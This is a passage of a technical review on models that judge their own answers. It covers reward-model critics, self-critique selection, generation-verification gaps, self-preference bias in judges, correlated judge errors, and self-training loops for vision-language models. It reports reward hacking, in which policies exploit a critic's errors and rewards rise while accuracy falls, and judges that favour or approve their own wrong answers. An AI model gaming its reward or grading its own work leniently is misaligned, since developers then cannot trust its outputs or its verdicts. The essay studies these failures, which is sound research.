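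When the researchers used these critics to train policies, the order usually reversed. In seven of eight combinations of critic and policy size, the policy trained with a verdict-only critic reached a higher peak score from the reference judge than the one trained with a reasoning critic. Policies trained with verdict-only critics also fell less from their peaks, by an average of 60 rating points compared with 130. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning critic, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, while the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended at about 460 steps. Larger policies may exploit a critic's errors sooner, but these runs don't establish the cause.

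In one experiment, researchers removed the difference between the two kinds of critic by saving a single reasoning critic at intervals during its training and using each checkpoint to train a policy.

| Training steps of the critic | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the fixed test | 59.7 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

The step-250 checkpoint was a better source of reward than the step-300 checkpoint, although it was 3.1 points less accurate. Further training had improved the critic's verdicts on human-written stories, but a useful reward required good verdicts on the policy's own changing output. This was only one comparison, and the result might not hold in repeated runs.

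The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning makes critics better, but a difference in training may explain this. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning critics trained only by reinforcement learning also led to reward hacking, which is how the critics in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* learned to reason. In both studies, the policies that scored highest had critics that resembled the reference judge. Liu's reference judge reasoned, and the best critics had learned from its reasoning. The reference judge for the stories gave only a verdict, as did the critics that usually did best. Some of the best critics' apparent advantage may therefore come from resembling the reference judge.

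*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* raises this possibility and includes a small check with a different judge, which picked the stories from policies trained with verdict-only critics in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance. A high reference score also didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with a verdict-only critic began with the same line.

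Dash and colleagues found the same mismatch when they used fixed rules as the final test, so it doesn't depend on a reference model's judgments. For both verifiers, the gap between the approval rates for good and bad work was much larger on single checklist items than on whole answers.

| Verifier | $t-f$, whole answer | $t-f$, single items | IFEval, whole answer | IFEval, single items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
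| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.14 | 0.59 | 80.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.26 | 0.57 | 85.6 | 85.0 |

For the smaller verifier, the checklist produced the better policy, as expected. For the larger one, judging the whole answer worked slightly better, although by this measure those verdicts were less than half as informative as the checklist's. Dash and colleagues suggest that the rules miss some real faults. If a user asks for two science fiction books, a verifier may reject *1984* as political fiction. The rules check only that there are two items, so the rejection counts as an error and lowers the verifier's measured accuracy, but it may still be a sensible reward.

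A critic's size may be a better guide to its value as a reward than small differences in benchmark accuracy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a 14-billion-parameter verdict-only critic was rated 163 points higher than one trained with a critic of its own size, averaged over each policy's five best checkpoints. On the usual Elo scale, that means the reference judge would prefer it in about 72% of comparisons. A model that judges itself with its own weights can't get this advantage, because its critic is always the same size as its policy.

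## How reliably does such a model judge its own answers?

A developer can use a model's judgement of its own answers without training on it. In self-critique selection, the model generates many answers and picks one. The benchmark then scores that answer against a stored one, so generous grading by the model can't inflate the result. This makes the method a fairly clean test of how well a model judges its own work.

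### Choosing among 128 answers

Wang and colleagues had LLaVA-Critic-R1 write 128 answers to each question on five benchmarks: MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision, MMMU and MMStar. The model then compared the answers in pairs, kept the one it judged better from each pair, and repeated this until one answer remained after seven rounds. When the model rated two answers equally good, the program chose one at random.

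They compared this with three other ways of using the same 128 answers: a majority vote, a second knockout judged by the model as it was before critic training, and perfect selection, which counts a question as solved if any of the 128 answers is correct. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks for LLaVA-Critic-R1 and for LLaVA-Critic-R1+, which had policy training before its critic training.

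| Selection | LLaVA-Critic-R1 | LLaVA-Critic-R1+ |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 54.9 | 57.2 |
| Majority vote | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| Knockout judged by the model before critic training | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Knockout judged by the model itself | 64.0 | 63.5 |
| Perfect selection | 93.9 | 91.4 |

The paper's abstract reports a 13.8% gain from self-critique. This is relative to a single answer, and it averages 16.5% for LLaVA-Critic-R1 and 11.1% for LLaVA-Critic-R1+. Self-critique also beats a majority vote, by 5.7 points for LLaVA-Critic-R1 and 3.9 for LLaVA-Critic-R1+. This comparison is more informative because voting also uses all 128 answers but needs no judgement.

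Self-critique takes more computation than voting, since the model also has to write 127 comparisons. But using that extra computation for more votes would probably not have helped. Wang and colleagues found that voting stopped improving between 16 and 64 answers, while self-critique kept improving up to 64 and levelled off at about 128.

With the original Qwen model as judge, the knockout beat the majority vote by only 1.1 points. Critic training therefore made the model better at judging its own answers, not just those in the reward benchmarks. The improvement was uneven, though, with self-critique beating the vote by 11.2 points on MathVision but by only 2.3 on MMStar and 2.5 on MathVista.

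LLaVA-Critic-R1+ started 2.3 points ahead as a policy and finished half a point behind. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its weaker judgement, which is consistent with its lower scores on the reward benchmarks. Its 128 answers also included a correct one slightly less often, so its critic had fewer chances to pick a correct answer. Having each model judge the other's answers would separate the two causes, but the paper doesn't report this test.

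### Why perfect selection looks so good

On MathVision, LLaVA-Critic-R1's single answers were right 30.6% of the time, while picking a correct answer whenever the model had produced one would have scored 97.7%. This gap does not mean that the model can solve nearly every problem and merely fails to recognize its correct answers.

Many of the questions are multiple choice, including all of MMStar and most of MMMU. If a model picks the right option in only 5% of its attempts, the chance that it does so at least once in 128 is

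$$1 - 0.95^{128} = 99.9\%$$

A model that guessed at random among four options would also look almost perfect by this measure. Short numerical answers can be right by luck too, though less often.

A careful critic would reject a lucky guess because its reasoning is faulty, but perfect selection would count it as correct. The 30-point gap between self-critique and perfect selection therefore overstates what a better critic could gain. A fairer upper limit would count only questions for which at least one answer has sound reasoning, but someone would have to read the answers to find those questions.

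### What a knockout requires of the critic

Suppose a critic prefers a correct answer to a wrong one with probability $p$. If only one of the 128 answers is correct, that answer has to win all seven rounds, which happens with probability $p^7$. A critic with 70% accuracy would find it 8% of the time, and one with 90% accuracy 48% of the time. Choosing at random would find it about 0.8% of the time.

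The task is much easier when several answers are correct. Two correct answers that meet can't both lose, and correct answers in different parts of the draw each have a chance to get through. If a share $q$ of the remaining answers is correct, the expected share after the next round is

$$q' = q^2 + 2q(1-q)\,p$$

With $q$ at 30% and $p$ at 70%, the share rises to 38.4% after one round. The table gives the probability that the winner after seven rounds is correct.

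| Critic's accuracy on a pair | One correct answer in 128 | Each answer has a 10% chance of being correct | Each answer has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.8% | 10% | 30% |
| 60% | 3% | 29% | 63% |
| 70% | 8% | 60% | 89% |
| 90% | 48% | 99% | over 99% |

Self-critique raised LLaVA-Critic-R1's accuracy on MathVision from 30.6% to 44.1%. This is a smaller gain than the calculation above implies, since even a mediocre critic should do very well on questions that the policy sometimes gets right. If all the questions were equally hard, a critic that was right about 54% of the time would achieve the same gain. The questions surely vary in difficulty, so the critic's real accuracy is probably higher, but something in the calculation must be too optimistic.

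The most likely fault is the assumption that each comparison is an independent chance to be right. If a model tends to rate answers with a particular mistake above correct ones, it will do so in round after round. And if it also tends to make that mistake, many of the 128 answers will contain it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, observed that each further round of a similar tournament usually added less accuracy than the round before. They suggest that the wrong answers left in the later rounds are the ones that benefit from the verifier's errors. But the gains would also shrink once most of the remaining answers were correct, so the pattern doesn't establish their explanation.

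### Defining the generation-verification gap

Self-critique selection can work only if a model checks answers better than it produces them. Song and colleagues turn this into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap. For a policy $f$ and a verifier $g$, it is

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

where $J$ is average accuracy, or another measure of quality, and $f_g$ stands for the policy's answers after filtering or reweighting by the verifier's grades.

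Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly and, as verifier, approves 90% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 45 correct and 30 wrong. Accuracy among the kept answers is 60%, up from 50%, so the gap is 10 points. If the model approved everything, the gap would be zero. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement. Here that would be 10 points out of 50, or 20%.

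*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) instead defines a gap as existing when a verifier's choice among $n$ answers is right more often than a single answer is. By this definition, LLaVA-Critic-R1 has a gap of 9.1 points on the five benchmarks. But majority voting alone produces a gap of 3.4 points without reading the reasoning, so such a gap doesn't prove that a model can judge.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which have had no instruction tuning. They sampled 128 answers to each question and had a model grade each answer once. On mathematics questions, the smallest models had no gap with almost every grading method, even though they answered some questions correctly. Among larger models, the relative gap rose with pretraining compute, at least with the more reliable grading methods.

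They also varied the sizes of the policy and the verifier separately. A larger verifier widened the gap, while a larger policy narrowed it because a better policy's mistakes are harder to detect. The gap is therefore largest when a strong verifier checks a weaker policy, which is impossible when the two share weights.

The gap depends on the model as well as the task. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on 288 small sudoku puzzles, where checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of them, and selecting answers by its own verdicts raised this by 17 points. Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing. The researchers suggest that the smaller models had seen mathematics being checked during pretraining, but not sudoku.

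When they trained Qwen-1.5 models repeatedly on the models' own selected answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The chance that a large set of samples contained at least one correct answer also fell. A model trained on its own choices can therefore end up with fewer correct answers to choose from. The same happened to LLaVA-Critic-R1+ after its extra training, although that training didn't use the model's own choices.

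### Recognising facts and recalling them

Facts are a harder case than mathematics, because a model can't work out who won a match. Song and colleagues expected no gap on trivia questions, and found a gap of less than one point for Qwen-2 models of every size. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) argue that there is a gap for facts, but only at certain stages of learning.

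They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a medicine that cures an imaginary disease, and wrote ten sentences expressing each one. They then trained eight open models on the sentences. Throughout training they asked each model to state the facts and to say whether correct and incorrect versions were true. All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. With more training, they could usually do both.

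Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap between recognising facts and stating them. The models quickly lost the ability to state the invented facts, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. When Davidson and colleagues instead trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models stated the new answer but accepted both as true. So a critic can still recognise facts that the policy can no longer state, but it can also wrongly accept the old answer when a fact has changed.

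Commercial models showed the same stages on real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If the two verdicts are independent, then given one correct and one incorrect score, it would accept only the correct one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the incorrect one 2.4% of the time. The models often could neither recall nor recognise lottery numbers, which few people write about, but they could do both for recent share prices. The gap between recognition and recall is widest for facts that a model has seen often enough to recognise but not often enough to recall.

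Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because their models had already learned the trivia thoroughly. That can't be the whole explanation, since the best Qwen-2 model answered only 41% of the questions, although that average could combine facts it knew well with facts it had never learned. Song and colleagues also had models judge their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves. A model may rate a basketball score it made up as more plausible than one made up by somebody else. Davidson and colleagues define a version of the gap for selection among a model's own answers, but they did not test such selection.

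### Does a model favour its own answers?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reported in 2024 that models rate their own text above text that people consider equally good. The effect was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. Such results are hard to interpret, because a model that writes better answers should prefer them.

Later studies have tried to separate bias from quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers and found that much of models' preference for their own answers was deserved, especially in stronger models. The harmful kind, preferring their own wrong answers, persisted mainly on questions where the models themselves did poorly. For open-ended questions, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each model's grades with those of three unrelated models. *The Judge Is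 Not Impartial* (2026), on medical questions, subtracts the rank a model gives its own answer from the average rank outside judges give it. Every judge ranks the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a remaining problem. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell right from wrong on that question, whoever wrote the answers. They therefore gave each judge two comparisons on the same question. In the first, the judge's own inferior answer competed with a better one. In the second, an equally unsuccessful answer from another model took its place. Self-preference is the difference between the probabilities of choosing the inferior answer:

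$$\Delta(x) = s(x, o_{\text{own}}, o_{\text{ref}}) - s(x, o_{\text{other}}, o_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer over the reference answer $o_{\text{ref}}$. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured.

The models behind that average differed widely. On MATH-500 the average reduction was 99%, yet Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points. Some other models favoured rivals' wrong answers, which offset this in the average. The Qwen2.5 family, which includes the language model inside LLaVA-Critic-R1, showed a consistent effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

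| Qwen2.5 judge | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 | 173 |
| 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 | 111 |
| 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 | 70 |
| 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 | 66 |
| 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 | 50 |

The excess grew with model size, although the larger models made fewer mistakes and so were tested on fewer questions. Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no excess on the same benchmark, so not all models of that size show the effect.

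It is unclear whether reasoning before the verdict helps. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects with their stricter control, and Qwen models seemed to favour their own answers more when they reasoned first. LLaVA-Critic-R1 is a Qwen model that always reasons first, but nobody has run this test on it.

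The correction changes the explanation for bad verdicts but doesn't improve the verdicts. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge still gave its own wrong answer slightly more than a 50% chance against a better one. Most of that was due to confusion about the question, but the verdicts would mislead a developer who relied on them, whatever the cause.

In self-critique selection, a model's general preference for its own style hardly matters, because the same model wrote all 128 candidates. It matters more when a critic compares its own policy's answers with another model's, or decides whether a single answer is good enough to accept. Confusion about the question harms all three uses.

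### Bias in vision-language judges

Self-preference also appears in models that judge descriptions of images. For *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) collected 1.29 million scores for image captions from 12 vision-language models. After separating preference from caption quality, they found that representative models still tended to favour their own captions, and some also favoured captions by models in the same family. They suggest that shared instruction data and reused connectors (the parts that pass image information to the language model) may cause this. Combining several models' scores reduced the bias without making the judgements less accurate. In their summary of these results, Koyama and colleagues did not use Roytburg and colleagues' control, so some of the preference may again come from captions that the judges found hard to assess.

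A vision-language critic may also fail to use the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links judges' heavy reliance on text to a preference for informative answers, even when the image should count against them. This would be a serious fault in a model that judges itself. If it invents details in a description because they sound plausible, it may prefer the description for the same reason.

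### Errors that judges share

A judge can mark a wrong answer correct without favouring the model that wrote it, because the judge would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows this by having models grade other models' answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers correct when it agreed with them. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Judges underestimated the accuracy of models stronger than themselves, whose correct answers they sometimes rejected.

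Using more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of pairs of judges in a group of ten. If all the pairs had this correlation $\rho$, averaging $n$ verdicts would reduce the noise only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. For ten judges this is about 3.5, and no number of judges could be worth more than five. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger correlation among accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. Davidson and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, both over 90% accurate on share prices, failed together more than twice as often as chance would predict.

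Some of this agreement may reflect mistakes in the labels, because a label that several judges reject is sometimes wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised judging models from different suppliers make correlated errors. It lists disagreement among the human raters, shared training and overly literal reading as possible causes.

These studies compare different models, and the errors of a policy and a critic with the same weights are likely to be at least as closely related. In the earlier example, the policy and the critic were each right 80% of the time. The table extends that example to errors that overlap only partly.

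| Correlation between errors | Wrong answers rejected | Approved answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 94% |
| 0.21 | 63% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 86% |
| 1 | 0% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues don't report this correlation for LLaVA-Critic-R1. The model gains more from judging its own answers than from a majority vote, so its judgement doesn't merely repeat its answers. But the small text model that became 16.7 points better at judging another model's solutions gained only 1.5 points from judging its own. A model's approval of its own answers is useful for ranking them, but it is weak evidence that the chosen answer is correct.

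A critic from another model family would probably share fewer of the policy's mistakes, though the correlations between companies suggest it would still share many. Giving the critic information that the policy didn't have may help more. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), judges that could see the correct answer showed little self-preference, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of defending a wrong answer when the right one is visible. When there is no reference answer, Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For a model that judges itself, that set should include the model's own wrong answers, and the most useful figure would be the share of them it approves.

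## How close are multimodal models to improving themselves by their own judgement?

Wang and colleagues present critic training as a path towards "scalable, self-improving multimodal systems", but LLaVA-Critic-R1 did not improve itself. People and GPT models supplied its preference labels, and it went through critic training only once. It used its own judgements to choose among finished answers, but not to update its weights. Wang and colleagues hope later researchers will use a model's judgements of its own answers as feedback.

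### The missing loop

To improve by its own judgement, a model would have to go through a cycle:

1. The model writes several answers to each question about a set of images that nobody has labelled.
2. The same model judges the answers.
3. Training makes the approved answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.
4. Researchers test the new version in both roles. They compare its answers with stored labels, and its verdicts with known verdicts on a fixed set of answers, including wrong ones from earlier versions.
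5. The new version returns to the first step.

Only testing needs outside labels, and these stay out of training. Without the tests, nobody could tell whether the model was giving better answers or drifting towards always saying yes, or notice that it was forgetting how to judge. One successful round isn't enough to show self-improvement, because it may only bring out abilities the model already had.

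In 2024, Yuan and colleagues completed two rounds of training a text model on answers it had judged itself, and measured how well it answered and judged. With images, Xiong and colleagues ran three rounds of training on LLaVA-OneVision's answers, but a separate model, LLaVA-Critic, judged them.

### What images add

A policy and critic that share weights are likely to share more errors in perception than in arithmetic. The critic can repeat each calculation in a proof because the whole proof is in its prompt. To check an answer about a photograph, however, it has to interpret the photograph again with the same weights the policy used. If the model misidentified a shadow as an object the first time, further reasoning may not correct the mistake.

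A critic can also prefer a fluent answer without looking at the image. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Vision-SR1* that ordinary policy training encourages a similar habit. A reward for the final answer doesn't directly supervise what the model writes about the image. The language part of the model, which is usually stronger than the visual part, can therefore learn to answer from what is generally likely rather than from the image.

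Fixed rules can catch some of these mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that marks a region of an image. A program can divide the overlap between the predicted and correct regions by the total area they cover, and give a reward if the result is at least 0.9. They also count a threshold on CLIP similarity as a verifiable reward. But CLIP is a trained model that rates how well a text fits an image, so this reward can repeat its mistakes. And no rule can decide whether a paragraph about a street scene is accurate and mentions what matters.

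### One mug counted as two

*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an error shared by several of a model's answers with a photograph that contains one mug. The model answers five times how many mugs there are, and three of its answers are two. There is no stored label, so the most common answer, two, becomes the label.

Suppose the other two answers are correct. The wrong answers get a reward of 1 and the correct ones get 0, so their GRPO advantages are +0.82 and −1.22. Training therefore makes the miscount more likely. The table shows the effect of training that raises the chance of answering "two" from 60% to 80%, assuming every answer is either "one" or "two".

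| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a single answer is wrong | 60% | 80% |
| Chance that the majority of five is wrong | 68% | 94% |
| Average reward | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 20% |

The average reward rises while accuracy halves, and the wrong label becomes harder to correct with each round. A written verdict from the same model might not help, because whatever made it report a second mug when it answered, such as a reflection, is still in the photograph when it judges.

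### Training on a majority vote

*VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on this kind of label. It began with two copies of one vision-language model and a collection of images without questions. One copy, the questioner, learned to write questions, and the other, the reasoner, learned to answer them. Each copy stayed frozen while the other trained.

The reasoner answers each question several times. If $c$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the questioner earns

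$$r = 1 - |2c - 1|$$

minus a penalty for repeating similar questions about the same image. A question on which half of the answers agree earns 1, and one on which 90% agree earns 0.2. He and colleagues then kept the questions with $c$ between 0.25 and 0.75 and trained the reasoner to give the majority answer. This selection gives GRPO groups with mixed rewards to learn from, but as Heakl and colleagues point out, it also favours the questions on which a majority vote is least reliable.

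He et al. report results from three rounds for each of three models. Most of their printed averages don't match the individual scores, so the table uses averages recalculated from the seven benchmark scores. For comparison, it includes reasoners trained on questions from an untrained questioner.

| Model | Before | Untrained questioner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.2 | 39.4 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
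| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.4 | 46.1 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 49.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, supervised | 52.4 | 45.8 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 51.3 |

Only the smallest model improved in every round. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored lower after each of the first two rounds than after training with an untrained questioner, then gained 9 points in the third. MiMo-VL, which started with the highest score, finished about a point lower than it began, although the printed averages show a gain of 2.1 points.

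The Qwen models' starting scores also look too low. The smaller model scored 20.0 on MMMU, which He and colleagues describe as a set of four-choice questions, and 32.8 on HallusionBench, which asks yes-or-no questions. Guessing would score about 25 on MMMU and 50 on HallusionBench. For the larger model, He and colleagues measured 23.1 on MMMU before training, while Wang and colleagues measured 50.6. The two teams may have used different prompts or different parts of the benchmark, but the grader probably rejected many of the original answers because of their format. Some of the gain would then come from learning to give answers in a format the grader accepts. The smaller model's HallusionBench score rose to 90.5, which accounts for 44% of its total improvement.

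He and colleagues also trained both Qwen models with GRPO on the human-written questions and answers that came with the images. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7 after this training, slightly above VisPlay's 49.9. With HallusionBench excluded from the averages, training on the human-written data scores higher than VisPlay by 5.2 points for the larger model and 1.8 for the smaller one.

To check the labels, He and colleagues had each round's questioner write questions about the same 200 images, and another language model estimated what percentage of the majority answers were right. The estimate fell from 72% in the first round to 65% and then 61%. They attribute the decline to harder questions. But the original model's accuracy on the three sets of questions fell only from 39.0% to 36.0%, so difficulty probably explains just part of it. The voters may also have begun to agree on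 wrong answers more often. The reasoner still improved on all three sets. He and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively verify the data their models generate.

### Answering again without the image

*Vision-SR1* describes a loop that uses stored answers instead of votes. The model first writes a description that should contain everything the question requires, then reasons and answers. The same model then answers again, given only the question and the description. A program compares both answers with the stored one, and the description earns a reward if the second answer is right.

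This would catch the miscounted mug, because a description with two mugs leads to the answer "two", which doesn't match the stored "one". The stored label determines whether the answer is correct, and the model's second attempt only tests whether its description was sufficient. A description that includes the right answer can also earn the reward even if everything else in it is invented.

Li and colleagues ran 200 steps of this training on about 47,000 examples from 24 existing datasets, so this was a single training run with outside labels, not a series of rounds. They put the overhead of answering twice at 10–15% in one place and about 20% in another, but their training times for a 7-billion-parameter model, 10.5 hours without the second answer and 13 with it, imply 24%. They argue that an outside judge would cost more, because it needs its own processor or paid calls to a commercial model.

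### Judging single facts instead of answers

Heakl and colleagues come closest to the missing loop. Their method, VQS, has the model judge small facts about an image instead of whole answers. It starts with two copies of a Qwen3-VL model. One copy, the parser, turns each image into a structured record of the objects in a photograph, the values in a chart or the arrows in a diagram. Fixed programs from 70 families of templates then write questions about the record and compute the answers. For the photograph of the mug, a program selects the mugs in the record and counts them.

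The parser also serves as the checker. It looks at the image again and answers yes or no on whether each fact the program used is correct. A question stays in the training set only if the checker confirms every fact and the parser can't usually guess the answer without the image. The second copy, the solver, must also answer it correctly in at least one of eight attempts but not all of them. The solver then trains on these questions with GRPO, with correctness weighted 0.9 and format 0.1, as in LLaVA-Critic-R1.

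The checker's verdicts are also used to train the parser. For each image, the parser writes four records, and the checker confirms or rejects every fact in them. In one example, a record wrongly makes a mug blue and puts it on the wrong side of a book, so only six of its eight facts pass. The best record becomes a training example if its share of confirmed facts is at least 0.1 above the average of the four. This produced 4,792 examples from 12,000 images. The rule offers some protection against always-yes collapse, because if the checker approved everything, all four records would tie and none would become a training example.

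On the same 500 questions, human raters compared the resulting labels with those from a majority vote over five answers and those from a model judge that chose an acceptable answer from the same five. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Heakl and colleagues report.

| Source of the label | Labels kept | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 460 | 351 | 109 |
| Model judge | 454 | 373 | 81 |
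| Program and fact checks | 380 | 359 | 21 |

All three methods kept similar numbers of correct labels, but the majority vote kept five times as many wrong ones as VQS. The model judge did better than the majority vote, but 18% of the labels it kept were wrong. LLaVA-Critic-R1 also did better than a majority vote when selecting among its own answers.

One round raised the average over ten benchmarks by 3.2 points for the 2-billion-parameter model, 2.3 for the 4-billion and 2.4 for the 8-billion. Heakl and colleagues trained the smallest model for two more rounds on the same images, which brought its total gain to 3.4 and then 3.8 points. They stopped while it was still improving. One round also raised the averages of Gemma, InternVL and Llama models by 1.5 to 1.8 points. The Llama result is particularly useful evidence because Llama models rarely benefit from meaningless rewards.

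The models improved mostly on questions that require combining facts. Two benchmarks, MMMU and ScienceQA, account for about half of the total gain in the smallest and largest Qwen models and two thirds in the middle one. The 2-billion-parameter solver's score rose 7.4 points on questions that required subtracting two chart values and fell 0.2 points on questions about whether an object was present. The part of the network that processes images was frozen during training, so the model mainly learned to make better use of the visual information it already extracted.

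### How much the model's own verdicts contributed

Heakl and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method, which gives some idea of how much self-judgement matters. All the scores are averages over ten benchmarks for the 2-billion-parameter solver, which started at 59.2.

| Version | Solver's average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 62.4 |
| No fact checks on the questions | 60.9 |
| Parser trained on a randomly chosen record | 61.5 |
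| Parser not trained | 58.0 |

Removing the fact checks lets every question pass, as if the checker always answered yes, and cuts the gain by about half, from 3.2 points to 1.7. Choosing the parser's training examples by verdict matters less. The full method raises the solver's average by 4.4 points over an untrained parser, and training the parser on its own records, chosen at random, already accounts for 3.5 of those points.

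Questions from the untrained parser made the solver worse, and Heakl and colleagues suggest that this was because 13% of the questions had wrong answers. But the share of wrong labels can't be the whole reason, because majority-vote methods usually produced small gains in their comparisons, even though 24% of majority-vote labels were wrong in the human evaluation.

### Does the checker share the parser's mistakes?

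The parser and the checker share weights, so Heakl and colleagues tested whether the checker misses errors the parser makes. They took 1,170 facts from the parser's records and added 247 false ones made by changing a number or a label. The checker rejected 244 of the false facts. The researchers conclude that the checker doesn't simply approve what the parser writes.

But the parser hadn't made those 247 mistakes itself, and its own mistakes are a better test of shared perception. The checker accepted 94.4% of the parser's facts, while human raters elsewhere in the study found that 87.6% of a trained parser's facts were correct. If the audited records were equally accurate, at least 6.8% of the facts were false but accepted. The checker would then have accepted more than half of the parser's own false facts, compared with about 1% of the planted ones. This estimate is rough because the two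 samples may differ, but the gap between the acceptance rates is very large.

Other models that graded the same facts disagreed with the checker mostly about diagrams. At least two of the four other models rejected 26.7% of the diagram arrows that the checker had accepted, 8.3% of the chart values and none of the claims that an object was present. Heakl and colleagues note that these rejections may also be mistakes. They also found that two larger checkers from different families agreed with each other more than the small checker agreed with the larger model from its own family. A second check by an equally small model from another family may therefore add little.

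Training the parser did make its records more accurate by human standards. When Heakl and colleagues compared them with existing annotations, a combined measure of missed and invented facts improved by 5.0 points for photographs, 6.6 for charts and 7.4 for diagrams. However, they made these comparisons and the audit for only one round, so the results don't show whether the checker became more lenient over the next two rounds, or whether the share of wrong labels grew as it had in *VisPlay*.

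### How the methods compare

Heakl and colleagues tested VQS against VisPlay and four other self-training methods called EvoLMM, iReasoner, Vision-Zero and VISE. The table gives the change in the ten-benchmark average for three sizes of Qwen3-VL.

| Method | Source of the reward | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay | Majority vote | +0.26 | −0.23 | +0.21 |
| EvoLMM | Share of five answers that agree | +0.32 | +0.19 | +0.28 |
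| iReasoner | Agreement among answers and reasoning steps | +0.45 | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Vision-Zero | Result of a game | +0.78 | +0.49 | +0.65 |
| VISE | Same region found in a transformed image | +1.01 | +1.04 | +0.66 |
| VQS | Answer computed from checked facts | +3.18 | +2.32 | +2.43 |

These scores come from VQS's developers, who had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. Still, the order makes sense, since the methods that reward agreement alone gained less than half a point and those that add something outside the model's control gained more. VisPlay's gain of 18.6 points on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL shrank to almost nothing on a newer model with a more normal starting score, which supports the suspicion that much of the original gain came from fixing the form of the answers.

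Other systems from 2026 have the model filter its own questions. In *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used one model to propose and filter questions, then trained it both to ask and to answer. They kept the questions diverse to prevent training from collapsing. With the same budget, this worked better than training on the original fixed data, and the model still answered questions at least competitively. *RISE* (2026) describes a single model that alternates between asking and answering at short intervals, while a supervisor checks the quality of the questions and labels.

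In image and video generation, the judge and the generator can also be separate models. In *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language critic to reward separate image and video generators. (This is a different Wang from the first author of *LLaVA-Critic-R1*.) The generators improved through the critic's judgement rather than their own, and the critic had learned from a commercial model's reasoning and from preference labels.

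VQS kept improving over several rounds, more than LLaVA-Critic-R1 attempted. But it depends on human-written question templates, and its model never judges open-ended answers. VisPlay needs no templates, but its reasoner votes instead of judging. Neither reports a critic's accuracy on a fixed set of answers from round to round, the measurement that would show whether a model can keep improving as both author and judge.

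### Games with known outcomes

Outside evidence could correct errors that a model's own verdicts miss. In a game, the rules provide that evidence. Suppose three players see the photograph of the mug and a fourth sees a copy with the mug edited out. Each player describes its picture, then all four vote on who has the altered copy. A program can check the votes against the right answer, so nobody has to label the image, and the players can't raise their reward by judging generously.

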